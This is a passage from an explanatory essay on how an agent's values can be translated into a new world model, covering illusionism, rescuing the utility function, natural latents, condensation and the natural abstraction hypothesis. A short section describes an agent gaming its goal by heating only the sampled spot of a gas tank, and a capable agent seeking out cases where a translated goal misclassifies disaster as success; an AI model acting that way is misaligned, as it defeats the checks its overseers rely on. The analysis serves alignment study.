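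In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Keith Frankish (2024) replies that illusionism gives us no reason to think pain is less bad. When Hippocrates said that epilepsy was not a divine affliction, he wasn't denying that people had seizures. Illusionists likewise accept that people are in pain and deny only a theory about what pain is. Frankish also distrusts the comparison between the two Piotrs. He imagines Piotr's hour by remembering the worst pain he has had and adding the thought that it is irreducibly subjective. He imagines Zombie Piotr's hour by thinking of a few abstract desires and judgements, which seem less awful. But if illusionism is true, the pain he remembered was itself a complex state of the kind Zombie Piotr has. The two cases then differ only in the theory he added to one of them, which shouldn't make the pain worse.

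Frankish then tries to imagine feeling pain without any of the usual reactions, such as tension, anxiety, wanting relief, or even believing that one is in pain. He finds this almost impossible, and does not think such pain would be worse than having all the reactions without the feeling. Kammerer's example points the other way. Andrei has all of Piotr's reactions but feels only bliss, and Kammerer finds it unacceptable to say that Andrei's hour is as bad as Piotr's. These cases are so far from anything we have experienced that intuitions about them are weak evidence. Frankish's explanation of why Zombie Piotr's pain seems less bad is a good reason not to conclude that real pain matters less.

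It is less clear that the badness we attribute to pain carries over to whatever real process lies behind our talk of feelings. Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience* (2022), gives two reasons for doubt. First, we were so confident that pain is bad because its badness seemed obvious through introspection, and if introspection misleads us about what pain is, it may also mislead us about whether pain is bad. Second, there may be no definite answer about which creatures have the process. In humans it might involve both information that is available throughout the brain and a certain kind of activity in the cortex, and an animal might have only the first. Whether to call that animal conscious would then be a decision about words, and Kammerer thinks a creature's moral status can't depend on such a decision.

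The philosopher Leonard Dung disputes the second argument. According to Kammerer's *Sentientism still under threat* (2024), Dung suggests that our concept of consciousness includes enough conditions to pick out a single natural kind. One of these conditions is that there is usually a definite answer to whether something is conscious. Kammerer thinks the concept is unlikely to pick out a single kind, because the process in humans probably belongs to at least two, one defined by what it does and one by its neural make-up, and neither stands out enough to be the only candidate.

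The same paper says that the difference between denying that consciousness exists and saying it exists but is very unlike what it seems may be merely verbal. This is Stich's problem again, and it suggests that we shouldn't have to settle the question before deciding how to value pain.

Kammerer proposes to base ethics on something else that was present all along, such as desires. An animal in pain usually wants it to stop, and we can define wanting by its effects, without relying on introspection. Frankish similarly holds that pain is bad because it seizes our attention, disrupts our thoughts and makes us desperate for relief. Neither account would convince someone who doubted that frustrated desires are bad, but few people doubt it. Someone who cares about animals because their desires can be frustrated can keep caring about them whichever theory of consciousness turns out to be true.

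### Rescuing the utility function

Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends a general default he calls "rescuing the utility function", under which an agent that learns that X consists of Y should value Y as it valued X. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives the example of an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake and wants the world to be warm. Its scientists discover that heat is the motion of particles. Members of the species feel nothing when they picture particles moving, and some despair, believing that there is no real warmth in the universe.

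According to Arbital, these pessimists have confused a fact with a value judgement. Physics shows that heat is not fundamental, but it doesn't follow that only fundamental heat is worth having, and there is no reason to expect the things we care about to be basic to physics. Bath water is as warm as it was before the discovery. Johnston defends self-concern in a very similar way.

Yudkowsky acknowledges a limit to this argument. An agent that stopped caring about warmth completely and an agent that valued the motion of particles would both be consistent, and neither would want to change, so a confused agent can't use consistency to choose between them. He appeals instead to the intuition that it isn't very sensible to end up valuing nothing. He also suggests asking what we would have valued if we had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told us to panic about it.

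The default does not always favour whatever most resembles the old concept. Suppose the species had built a moral theory on the belief that caloric makes warm things good. The closest thing to caloric in modern physics might be electricity, which also flows, but it would be absurd to start valuing electricity. The article recommends going back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory and attaching those to the motion of particles. Similarly, the witch-hunter could keep his concern for his neighbours' children and cattle and give up the hatred of witches that he built on it.

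It is harder to say how far back to go. Nobody is born believing that all people have equal rights, and according to the article, Christian beliefs about souls helped to inspire the movement against slavery. An agent that discarded every conviction with a false belief in its history might discard this one, but an agent that kept all its moral theories would also keep some cruel ones. The article describes several possible rules, such as keeping a theory unless it has to be stretched a long way, or trusting only feelings that came before any theory. It concludes that all of them are consistent and does not choose between them.

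### Do people have a procedure for this?

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house, using a world model that contains coins, furniture and pets. When a prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics, the robot crashes because its utility function no longer receives the kind of input it needs.

Wei Dai thinks people keep functioning after they study physics because they never replace their everyday model of themselves, other people and ordinary objects with one from physics. They turn to science only for particular predictions. This works well, and it means nobody has had to decide which movements of particles count as pain or which count as oneself. In the everyday model, pain is like a label attached to a person, and being selfish means giving special treatment to the object labelled "self", but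 a list of particles and their positions has no such labels.

Wei Dai doubts that this approach would still work in a future where people could copy or merge their minds. Someone with a million copies would have to answer Parfit's question about the divided brain in practice. We might then need to translate our values into new terms, and Wei Dai raises the possibility that there is no good way to do this. Many people would reject a translation that seemed arbitrary, but there may be no principled one, because evolution assembled our everyday model of the world out of various rules of thumb.

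Heat does little to answer this worry, because it is an unusually easy case. Arbital says it chose heat partly because we can picture how jostling particles would melt ice. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) similarly notes that most of the standard examples have a fairly obvious solution. One reader of Wei Dai's post objects that the difficulty is too many answers rather than none, since a great many new utility functions would have the robot collect coins just as before. This is probably right, but if many translations fit all of a person's past choices and disagree about copied minds, the person still needs a reason to pick one.

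### Religious goals after loss of faith

The LessWrong wiki gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example of an ontological crisis. Wei Dai disagrees, because a model of the world with gods, people and matter is not very different from one in which the number of gods is zero. He is right that the two models are easy to relate, but the effect on a person's values also depends on how much of what they valued involved God. If someone cared only about doing what God wants, their utility function still makes sense in the new model, but it gives every action the same value.

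Most people who lose their faith lose it gradually, and what they should do while they are unsure depends on what else they value. Suppose an hour of prayer is worth 1,000 if God exists and nothing otherwise, and God exists with probability *p*. The expected value of that hour is 1,000*p*. Someone who values nothing else should go on praying even if *p* is one in a million. Someone who also values an hour with friends at 1, whether or not God exists, should spend the hour with friends instead once *p* falls below one in a thousand, even though they are not yet certain that there is no God.

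Arbital describes three options for a person whose whole morality was based on God's commands. They can despair, obey the nearest thing to God they can find, or go back to the feelings they had before they adopted that morality. The nearest thing is a poor choice, as Kammerer's comparison between consciousness and God shows. It might be nature as a whole, or aliens running a simulation we live in. Believers thought they should obey God because he was perfectly good, and there is no reason to think this of nature or the aliens. Going back to the earlier feelings often works better. A believer who fed the hungry because God commanded it probably felt sorry for them as well, and can go on feeding them for that reason.

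A widow's greatest hope might be to reunite with her husband in heaven. If she stops believing in heaven and goes back to the feelings behind this hope, she finds that she loves him and wants to be with him, which her new model rules out. Tending his grave or telling her grandchildren about him may be worth doing, but neither is a reunion, and the idea of rescuing her values doesn't settle how much of the old value these activities should inherit. Asking what she would have wanted if she had always known the truth doesn't help much either, because although she might never have formed the hope, that is no reason for her to stop wishing it could come true.

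She doesn't have to find a substitute for the reunion. If she is certain that nothing she does can bring it about, she can go on valuing it and her other values will determine what she does, because the reunion adds the same amount to every option. If she instead transferred its full value to tending the grave, she might neglect her grandchildren. If she is not quite certain, and the reunion matters enormously to her, even a very small chance of it could outweigh everything else.

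## When is a concept guaranteed to translate into another model?

Physicists kept the concept of temperature when they stopped believing that heat was an invisible fluid called caloric. They would still agree with an eighteenth-century chemist about which of two baths is warmer. A widow's hope of a reunion in heaven may not survive a change in her beliefs so easily. An agent would like to know which of its concepts will carry over to a new model before it has seen that model. This is difficult because two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal variables, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that any concept that meets a certain condition has a counterpart in a wide class of other models. An agent can check this condition within its own model.

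### Two agents who make the same predictions

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as two samples from a tank of gas. They give the same probability to every combination of values of *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may disagree about everything else. Alice explains the observables with a latent variable *A*, and Bob with a latent variable *B*. Alice wants a guarantee that *B* determines *A*, whichever latent variable Bob uses.

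The first requirement, mediation, applies to both agents. Each agent's latent must explain all the dependence between the observables, so that someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about *X*₂ by looking at *X*₁. For Bob this means

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *B*) = P(*X*₁ | *B*) P(*X*₂ | *B*).

The bias of a die mediates between its rolls. If we don't know the bias, a run of sixes makes another six more likely, but only because the run is evidence about the bias. Once we know the bias, earlier rolls don't help us predict the next one.

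The second requirement, redundancy, applies only to Alice. Each observable alone must be enough to recover her latent, so *A* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. For instance, in a photograph of a red bicycle, any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows that it is red.

A latent that meets both requirements is a natural latent. Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, a thermometer gives nearly the same reading in any sample of many molecules, so temperature is redundant. The molecules' chaotic motion soon destroys any other connection between distant samples, so temperature also mediates between them.

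### Why the translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Bob's latent *B* is a mediator, so all the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ share has to pass through it. Each observable contains *A*, so *A* is part of that shared information, and *B* must contain it too.

The proof starts by fixing a value of *B*, which makes the observables independent. Then *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are also independent. But they are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of an exact copy of itself only if it has a single possible value. Each value of *B* therefore leaves only one possible value for *A*.

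This shows that naturality is sufficient for the guarantee. It is also necessary, because Alice does not know which latent Bob uses. Bob might explain the gas by memorising the first sample, *X*₁, which is a mediator because someone who knows *X*₁ can learn nothing more about it from *X*₂. *A* must then be a function of *X*₁. If he memorises the second sample instead, *A* must be a function of *X*₂. To cover both cases, Alice needs a latent that she can recover from each observable alone, which is the redundancy condition.

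This proof of one-way translation requires only that Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates; Alice's need not mediate. If hers also mediates, it includes everything the observables share. A natural latent is therefore both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other, so the two contain the same information.

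The theorem gives an agent a way to translate its goal into a new model. Suppose Alice's utility depends on the temperature *A*, and she replaces her model with Bob's. Since *B* determines *A*, there is a function *g* with *A* = *g*(*B*), and her new utility function is *U*(*g*(*B*)). She can calculate *g* by taking a value of *B*, using the new model to generate a gas sample that this value could produce, and computing the sample's temperature with *f*₁. De Blanc's φ was only the best fit that a search could find, and it blurred the middle of a corridor. When the theorem's conditions hold exactly, *g* has no such blur, because every sample generated from a given value of *B* has the same temperature.

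### Two thousand coin flips

The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure errors with conditional entropy, the average number of bits of uncertainty left about one thing once we know another. It is zero if the second determines the first, and 1 bit if the first is still as uncertain as a fair coin toss.

In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is in effect whichever side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables. The coin's bias mediates between them exactly, because the flips are independent once we know the bias. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch almost always has the same median.

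For someone who has seen only the second batch, the remaining uncertainty about the first median averages 0.058 bits. It is this small because a thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one-half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then at most 1 bit.

In the approximate theorem, the uncertainty about a redundant latent, given a mediator, is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors is nonzero, and counting them separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits, so the general bound holds but is about three times the actual value.

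The coin also shows that a translation can work in only one direction. Flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and flips of one that lands heads 90% of the time will almost certainly have the same median, so the bias determines the median but not vice versa. The two batches share nearly 4 bits of information, of which the median accounts for only about 1. The median is therefore nearly redundant but far from natural. A gambler who cares only whether the coin favours heads can still express that concern in any model that explains the flips.

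The size of the batches matters because one flip reveals very little about the bias. If each observable were a single flip, the median would not be redundant. Wentworth and Lorell's error bound also grows with the number of observables, and they recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 instead of 1,000 separate observables. Some things people value may need similar treatment. A single loan decision shows almost nothing about whether a bank treats its applicants fairly, but two batches of a thousand decisions might each show it clearly.

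### Condensation

Much of the world has structure at several levels. Two terriers have more in common than a terrier and a wolfhound, and a terrier and a wolfhound have more in common than a terrier and a cat. No single latent can be natural over all these animals, because one that explained everything the terriers share would include facts we couldn't recover from the cat. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with a whole system of latents.

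Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the theory by imagining an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of their questions. The aim is for the clerk to fetch as little text as possible in total. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, it helps to put the equations in a separate notebook tagged with both subjects. Otherwise the clerk will fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both.

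In the mathematical version, the questions are random variables *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ. Each notebook is a latent variable *Y*_S, where *S* is its scope, the set of observables it contributes to. It must be possible to reconstruct each observable from the latents whose scope includes it. The conditioned score for a set of observables *Q* adds up the entropy of every latent the clerk has to fetch:

score(*Q*) = Σ H(*Y*_S | all latents whose scope is larger than *S* and includes it),

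where the sum runs over every scope *S* that overlaps *Q*. The entropies are conditional because a notebook on fluid mechanics can assume that the reader also has the one on differential equations. The score can never be lower than H(*X*_Q), the information in the observables themselves. A condensation is perfect if its score equals this minimum for every *Q*.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words are then chosen independently, each equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. This makes four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word choice. The table compares three ways of organizing this information, with all quantities in bits.

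| Question | Minimum | Each word filed whole | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the scheme that files the topic under all three words is perfect. In the last column, word 1 needs its own copy of the topic, so anyone who asks about word 1 together with another word has to read the topic twice.

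A set of latents is a perfect condensation exactly when it meets two conditions, which resemble redundancy and mediation. First, any single observable in a latent's scope must be enough to recover it, as "cat" is enough to recover the topic. Second, latents may depend on one another only through latents of broader scope. For example, once we know the topic, the choices of word 1 and word 2 are independent.

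If Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same observables, then for any scope, Alice's latents at that scope and all scopes that include it jointly determine Bob's latents at those scopes, and vice versa. Their individual latents need not match. Suppose Alice's private latent for word 1 separates "cat or hammer" from "dog or saw", while Bob's separates "cat or saw" from "dog or hammer". Both schemes are perfect, but knowing that Alice's latent has the value "cat or hammer" isn't enough to determine the value of Bob's. Someone who also knows that the topic is animals can infer that the word is "cat" and that Bob's latent has the value "cat or saw". An agent that values a narrow concept may therefore have to translate it together with the broader concepts above it.

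Natural latents are a special case. An exact natural latent over some observables gives a perfect condensation when we file the latent under the full set of observables, file each observable under itself, and leave every other scope empty. No scope is broader than the full set, so the agreement theorem implies that any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, as Wentworth and Lorell proved directly.

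The reverse construction starts from a good condensation and gives something weaker than a natural latent. The latents that contribute to more than one of a chosen group of observables together mediate between those observables. We can recover this combined latent from the group with any one observable left out, but not always from a single observable. It is a full natural latent if everything the observables share is in latents that contribute to all of them.

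### Clusters, dice and random walks

Clustering illustrates a condensation with several levels. Suppose 36 points on a plane form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. Clusters in the same group have centres close together, and all four clusters have the same shape, either round or slanted left or right. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on the full set, but it does badly on a question about the last point alone, because it has to use information about every earlier point. A neural network that turns one long random vector into all 36 points needs the whole vector to answer any question. A model with latents for the shape, the group centres and the cluster centres, plus some noise for each point, uses close to the minimum information needed for most questions.

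It does not quite reach the minimum because one point gives only a rough idea of where its cluster's centre is. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) proves that the gap between score and minimum always has two non-negative parts. One is dependence among the latents that the hierarchy of scopes does not explain, and the other is the uncertainty that remains about the latents after we see the observables in question. Filing the topic under only two words causes the first part, and the imprecise cluster centres cause the second.

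Few interesting systems let us recover every latent from one observation, so Eisenstat has developed a looser standard called almost perfect condensation. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) gives an example in which someone draws several biased dice from a bag, and each observation is the sum of a roll of two of them. We learn little about either die from one sum, but we can work out the biases from many. An almost perfect condensation has a limited number of latents, and we must be able to recover each one from a large enough share of the observables it contributes to. If two agents have such condensations, and no two shared latents in either contribute to nearly the same observables, their latents match one to one.

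Without that separation, the models match less closely. Eisenstat's example is a random walk, in which a walker repeatedly steps left or right at random. One agent might summarise the walk by the walker's position near the halfway point, then near the middle of each half, and so on. Another might use the same scheme but choose slightly different moments. The second agent's model may then leave out a position that the first agent's model includes, though a few of the positions it does include nearly determine the missing one. If the first agent cared where the walker was at noon, it might be able to translate that goal only into a combination of several of the second agent's variables.

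Eisenstat says the theory needs less artificial examples, and it doesn't yet include a practical way to find good condensations. The number of possible scopes doubles with every observable, so 50 observables have about 10¹⁵ possible scopes. Kirchner calculated scores for features of small language models but did not test the theory's central claim, that two good representations agree on their concepts.

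### Some concepts are not natural latents

An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be calculated from each observable separately and makes the observables independent once we know it. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, then places a third heads up if the first two match and tails up if they don't. Any two of the coins are independent, so no fact about the coins can be calculated from each one separately. But the three together are dependent, because any two determine the third. They therefore have no natural latent and no perfect condensation. Demski notes that interactions of this kind make even an approximately perfect condensation impossible for some systems.

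Concepts that people care about can have a similar structure. We can't tell from a single carbon atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, but we can from a piece of tissue large enough to contain DNA. Health is harder to infer from separate parts of the body, because a healthy liver is only weak evidence of a healthy heart. It might be easier to infer from each of two weeks in the person's life, since people who are healthy one week are usually healthy the next.

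In the three-coin example, the natural latent depends on how the agents divide the world into observables. If we treat the first two coins as one observable and the third as another, the natural latent is whether the first two match. If we instead treat the first coin as one observable and the other two as another, the natural latent is whether the first coin landed heads, even though the coins and their probabilities are the same. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on a division. According to Demski, Eisenstat avoids the term "observable variables" because dividing up what we observe already puts a conceptual frame on it. Demski prefers to think of the observables as questions we are interested in. On that reading, the theory helps an agent that already has some concepts to find others that go with them, but it does not supply the initial concepts.

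### When the agents' predictions differ

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the observables, and near agreement may not be enough. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a communication line that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. For Alice, the whole message is a natural latent between input and output, but for Bob, an empty latent is natural to within about a billionth of a bit, because he sees almost no dependence to explain. Their latents therefore differ by a million bits, even though their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used.

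We could object that these predictions are not close in any ordinary sense. One reader of the essay adds that a small amount of evidence should sometimes change an agent's concepts. A neuroscientist who reads a paper about one decisive experiment may start to describe the brain in new terms, even though the paper contains far less information than a brain. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that an agent can't infer that its concepts are safe just because it expects few surprises.

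To partly fix this, Wentworth and Lorell build the latent by drawing a fresh value for each observable given all the others. Alice's and Bob's latents still have very different distributions, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any value of the latent implies about the line. The method also works beyond this example, though the error bound again grows with the number of observables.

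In a scientific revolution, the old and new theories' predictions differ for some observations but usually match for many others, and the theorem can still apply to those. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use it to check whether their concepts will fit theories nobody has thought of yet. Suppose a Newtonian measures a ball's mass by weighing it and by rolling it slowly into another ball. Each measurement reveals the mass, and if their small errors are unrelated, mass is a natural latent between the results. A physicist who accepts special relativity makes almost the same predictions about both measurements, so the variables in the new theory must nearly determine the Newtonian mass. At these speeds, rest mass and relativistic mass each nearly determine it. The theorem guarantees a translation for slow balls, but it doesn't settle which of the two an agent that values mass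 should value in fast balls, where the two theories' predictions differ.

The agents also need a common description of the observables. If *X*₁ is a list of the positions of atoms, a quantum model with no atoms assigns it no probability, and de Blanc's agent still has its original translation problem. If *X*₁ is a thermometer reading, both models can predict it. The new model must also explain all the dependence between the observables. A model that omits some of this dependence because its builder thought it unimportant may also omit the old concept.

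Even when a translation exists, it may be difficult to use. The theorem shows that Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's, but if his latent is a memorised gas sample, he may never have thought about temperature. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that other minds tend to form the same concepts as we do, but that is a separate empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell add that people who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

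### Are the things people value natural latents?

No theorem shows that people's values depend only on natural latents, and some values clearly depend on other things. Someone may treasure the details of an evening that left traces only in their own memory. Those details are not redundant, so they are not part of any natural latent between that memory and the rest of the world. Condensation can represent them with latents that contribute to only one observable.

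The person who hopes that a missing friend is happy can't recover the friend's happiness from their observations if nothing they will ever observe depends on it. They could choose other variables, such as what the friend does and feels in each of two distant weeks, and the friend's happiness might well be a natural latent between those. But the theorem would then apply only if two agents made the same predictions about weeks that neither will observe, and they would have no evidence to bring their predictions into agreement.

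The guarantee also covers only the probabilities the agents started with, and an agent can change those by acting on its goal. Suppose Alice wants the tank of gas to be at 20°C, and her new model checks this by applying *f*₁ to the first sample. While the gas is undisturbed, *f*₂ gives the same answer from the second sample. But if the agent puts a small heater next to the first sample, *f*₁ gives 20°C while the rest of the tank stays cold, so the temperature is no longer redundant across the two samples. Checking both samples would guard against this, but the agent could then heat just those two places.

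Approximate guarantees, like de Blanc's method, don't account for how much is at stake. A translation that classifies a disaster as a success in one case in a million leaves only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty, far less than in Carol's coin example, but a capable agent may seek out that case.

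## Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

The theorem on natural latents guarantees that Bob's model contains the information in Alice's concept of temperature, but Bob may never think about temperature. If learners tended to form the same concepts by themselves, an agent could learn from the world what a tree or a healthy person is, and the designer would only have to point to the right concept. Researchers disagree about how often learners form the same concepts and why, and since 2024 several groups have studied trained neural networks to find out.

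### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposes that most of the high-level concepts people use are natural, because the physical world makes them useful. He expects these concepts to include the things people care about. He splits the idea into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything relevant to distant parts of the world. Predicting a sled's speed, for example, doesn't require knowing the position of every molecule in it. Human compatibility is the claim that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners come to use roughly the same summaries.

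Abstractions could be useful without being unique, since the world might allow several good sets of summaries, with people using one and machines another. One reader of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* accepts that abstractions are useful but doubts that they are unique, and points to competing schools within some sciences.

*Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research, gives the main reason to expect convergence. A mouse running from a cat has to track the cat's position and direction, but it can ignore the movement of each hair, because noise soon obscures any effect the hairs have. A person who wants to feed the cat can ignore the hairs too. If most details never affect anything an observer could predict, observers with very different aims will discard the same details.

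According to the review, Wentworth also thinks that the abstractions learners use are roughly discrete. One learner might track a gear's speed and its temperature, while another tracks only twice the speed plus three times the temperature. If every such mixture worked equally well, learners could end up with slightly different concepts. If abstractions are discrete, an islander near the equator may have no concept of snow, but two people who both have one can't have slightly different versions of it. This would help explain how people learn a word from a few examples. It would also help anyone who wants an agent to share a person's values, because strong optimisation exploits small mismatches between concepts.

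### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, accepts that learners often form the same concepts but explains this by analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar shapes, because they all had to move quickly through water. Squid hunt in the same water but look nothing like sharks, whose shape depends on having a spine. In the essay's analogy, learners should form the same concepts when they have similar data, similar tasks and similar pressures, such as the need to save memory. If one of these changes, their concepts may differ.

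Some of these pressures apply to every learner. An apple has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom at the atomic level, but a few numbers, such as its position and momentum, are often enough to predict what it will do. According to the essay, even aliens should have concepts of arithmetic and approximate objects, because no physical mind has unlimited computing power. Aliens who lived at our scale would probably also have concepts of containers and tools. They would be more likely to share our concepts of chairs and money if they studied the Earth or learned from human data.

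The essay's main example is an image classifier whose concept of an apple matches people's on ordinary photographs but diverges from it under optimisation. A change to the pixels that people see only as faint noise can make the classifier label an apple a toaster with high confidence. Optimising an image to maximise the classifier's "apple" score also takes it away from what people mean by an apple.

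According to the essay, Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several versions of each image at different resolutions and required them to classify every version the same way. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, an attack added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it coloured the elephant green and added spikes. The essay concludes that learners that see internet images converge on human-like concepts of mountains and elephants, but only if their design makes them treat different scales consistently. The example is better evidence that agreement depends on design than that the improved agreement is secure, because a different attack might still fool these classifiers with changes that make no sense to people.

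The essay applies the same distinction to "good". Some people believe that training gave Claude Opus 3, Anthropic's language model, a fairly general concept of goodness. If that concept is natural, handing decisions over to such systems is more likely to go well, and further retraining might even pull them away from goodness towards narrower goals. If it is only convergent, it may match the human concept in very many cases and still fail under strong optimisation, as "apple" did. Further reinforcement learning would then be more dangerous. The essay does not settle which is true, and raises the concern that a merely convergent concept could look sound until people came to depend on it.

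One reader of the essay replies that the important pressures, to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, are close to universal. This reader still guesses that "good" is not natural in general, though it might be for a system whose task is to predict people. Another notes that human moral instincts look like adaptations of intelligent primates that cooperate in large groups, so human cultures might share an idea of good that intelligent social insects would lack. A third objects that instincts and concepts are separate, since people have concepts of complete egoism and complete altruism without being completely egoistic or altruistic. On that view, the insects could understand human goodness without being moved by it. Their understanding would help a designer describe the goal, but it wouldn't help get the insects to adopt it.

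A reader discussing Wentworth's essay similarly finds "tree" a more plausible natural abstraction than "justice", because ideas of justice probably depend on social instincts with a long and accidental history. The reader adds that a concept can become natural if influential agents use it, since others then need it to predict what will happen, as with money.

### Do concepts depend on the observer?

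*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when learners share concepts, it is almost entirely because the learners are similar. For example, if two systems are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other has a black-and-white camera, only the first might form the concept "blue".

The essay uses a game to show how different goals could lead agents to form different concepts. An agent moves a cursor around a grid of 36 black or white pixels and can flip the pixel under it. One agent earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another earns points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle. If both agents have to use short programs, the first will probably form the concept "top half" and the second "outer rim". With enough memory, either could store a separate rule for each pixel and do without concepts. The essay warns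 that if the hypothesis requires learners to have similar sensors, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical learners agree.

A defender of the hypothesis replies that only the agents' surroundings have to be similar. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they formed concepts of both as their abilities grew. Weak or specialised agents may use different subsets of the natural abstractions, while very capable agents with broad aims will need nearly all of them. The defender accepts that a failure to converge among such capable agents with different goals would refute the hypothesis. Another reader imagines both players on the same board, where the first needs the concept "outer rim" to predict the second. These are good answers to the examples, but they make the hypothesis hard to test on limited systems, because a defender can blame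 any failure to converge on a lack of capability.

Goals may also matter less than the game suggests. Suppose an agent cares only about where one molecule of a gas will be in an hour. The motion is chaotic, so without extremely precise measurements the agent can do no better than use the gas's temperature, pressure and volume, as everyone else does. Goals matter more when even the best summary is too large to store. One reader of Wentworth's essay points out that what a file's owner wants affects which parts are best to discard, but not how best to compress the file without losing anything.

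Another objection is that things can be similar in one description and not in another. Colours that cluster when described by red, green and blue may not cluster when described by hue, saturation and lightness. A defender replies that information theory doesn't depend on clusters. If two sources produce dots on a page and someone smoothly warps the page, the clusters may disappear, but the best explanation of the dots still involves two sources. This answers the objection about coordinates, but a natural latent still depends on how we divide the world into observables.

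People with nearly identical brains can also form concepts that are hard to translate. Traditional Polynesian navigators track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this, and some thought the third island was an emergency refuge. The navigators had as much trouble with maps drawn from above. Each group could have learned the other's concepts eventually, so the example is stronger evidence against the idea that people automatically form the same concepts than against the idea that their concepts can be translated.

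For AI, a more immediate worry is that most systems learn from things people have made. A system that has to predict English captions will pick up the concepts of English speakers whether or not those concepts are natural. Some evidence of convergence comes from learners without such data. The review of Wentworth's research notes that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at particular angles, and that researchers found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. But it also describes networks that learned different representations of a simple algebraic task, even though they had the same design and saw the training examples in the same order. Line detectors and chess concepts are also weak evidence about whether a learner would arrive at a concept like health, because they are so useful for their particular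 tasks.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whatever kind of data they learn from. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms.

A neural network represents each input as a list of numbers, called a vector, and tends to give similar inputs nearby vectors. The numbers in a vision model have no direct counterparts in a language model, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbours. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image-caption pair, they listed the ten other pairs whose images were nearest in the vision model and the ten whose captions were nearest in the language model. Neighbour overlap is the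 average share of pairs that the two lists have in common. For unrelated models it would be about 10/1,023, or 1%.

Huh and colleagues found that stronger language models overlapped more with vision models, and took this as evidence of convergence, but the overlap was modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 13.5% between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, so on average the two models' lists share between one and two of their ten items. That is well above chance, but it falls far short of a shared model of reality.

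### Larger models can score higher by chance

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of vectors. To calculate linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), researchers make a table for each model with the similarity of every pair of inputs. They centre the tables by subtracting averages, then compare them:

CKA = ⟨*K*_A, *K*_B⟩ / (‖*K*_A‖ ‖*K*_B‖).

Here *K*_A and *K*_B are the centred tables, ⟨*K*_A, *K*_B⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖*K*‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional to each other.

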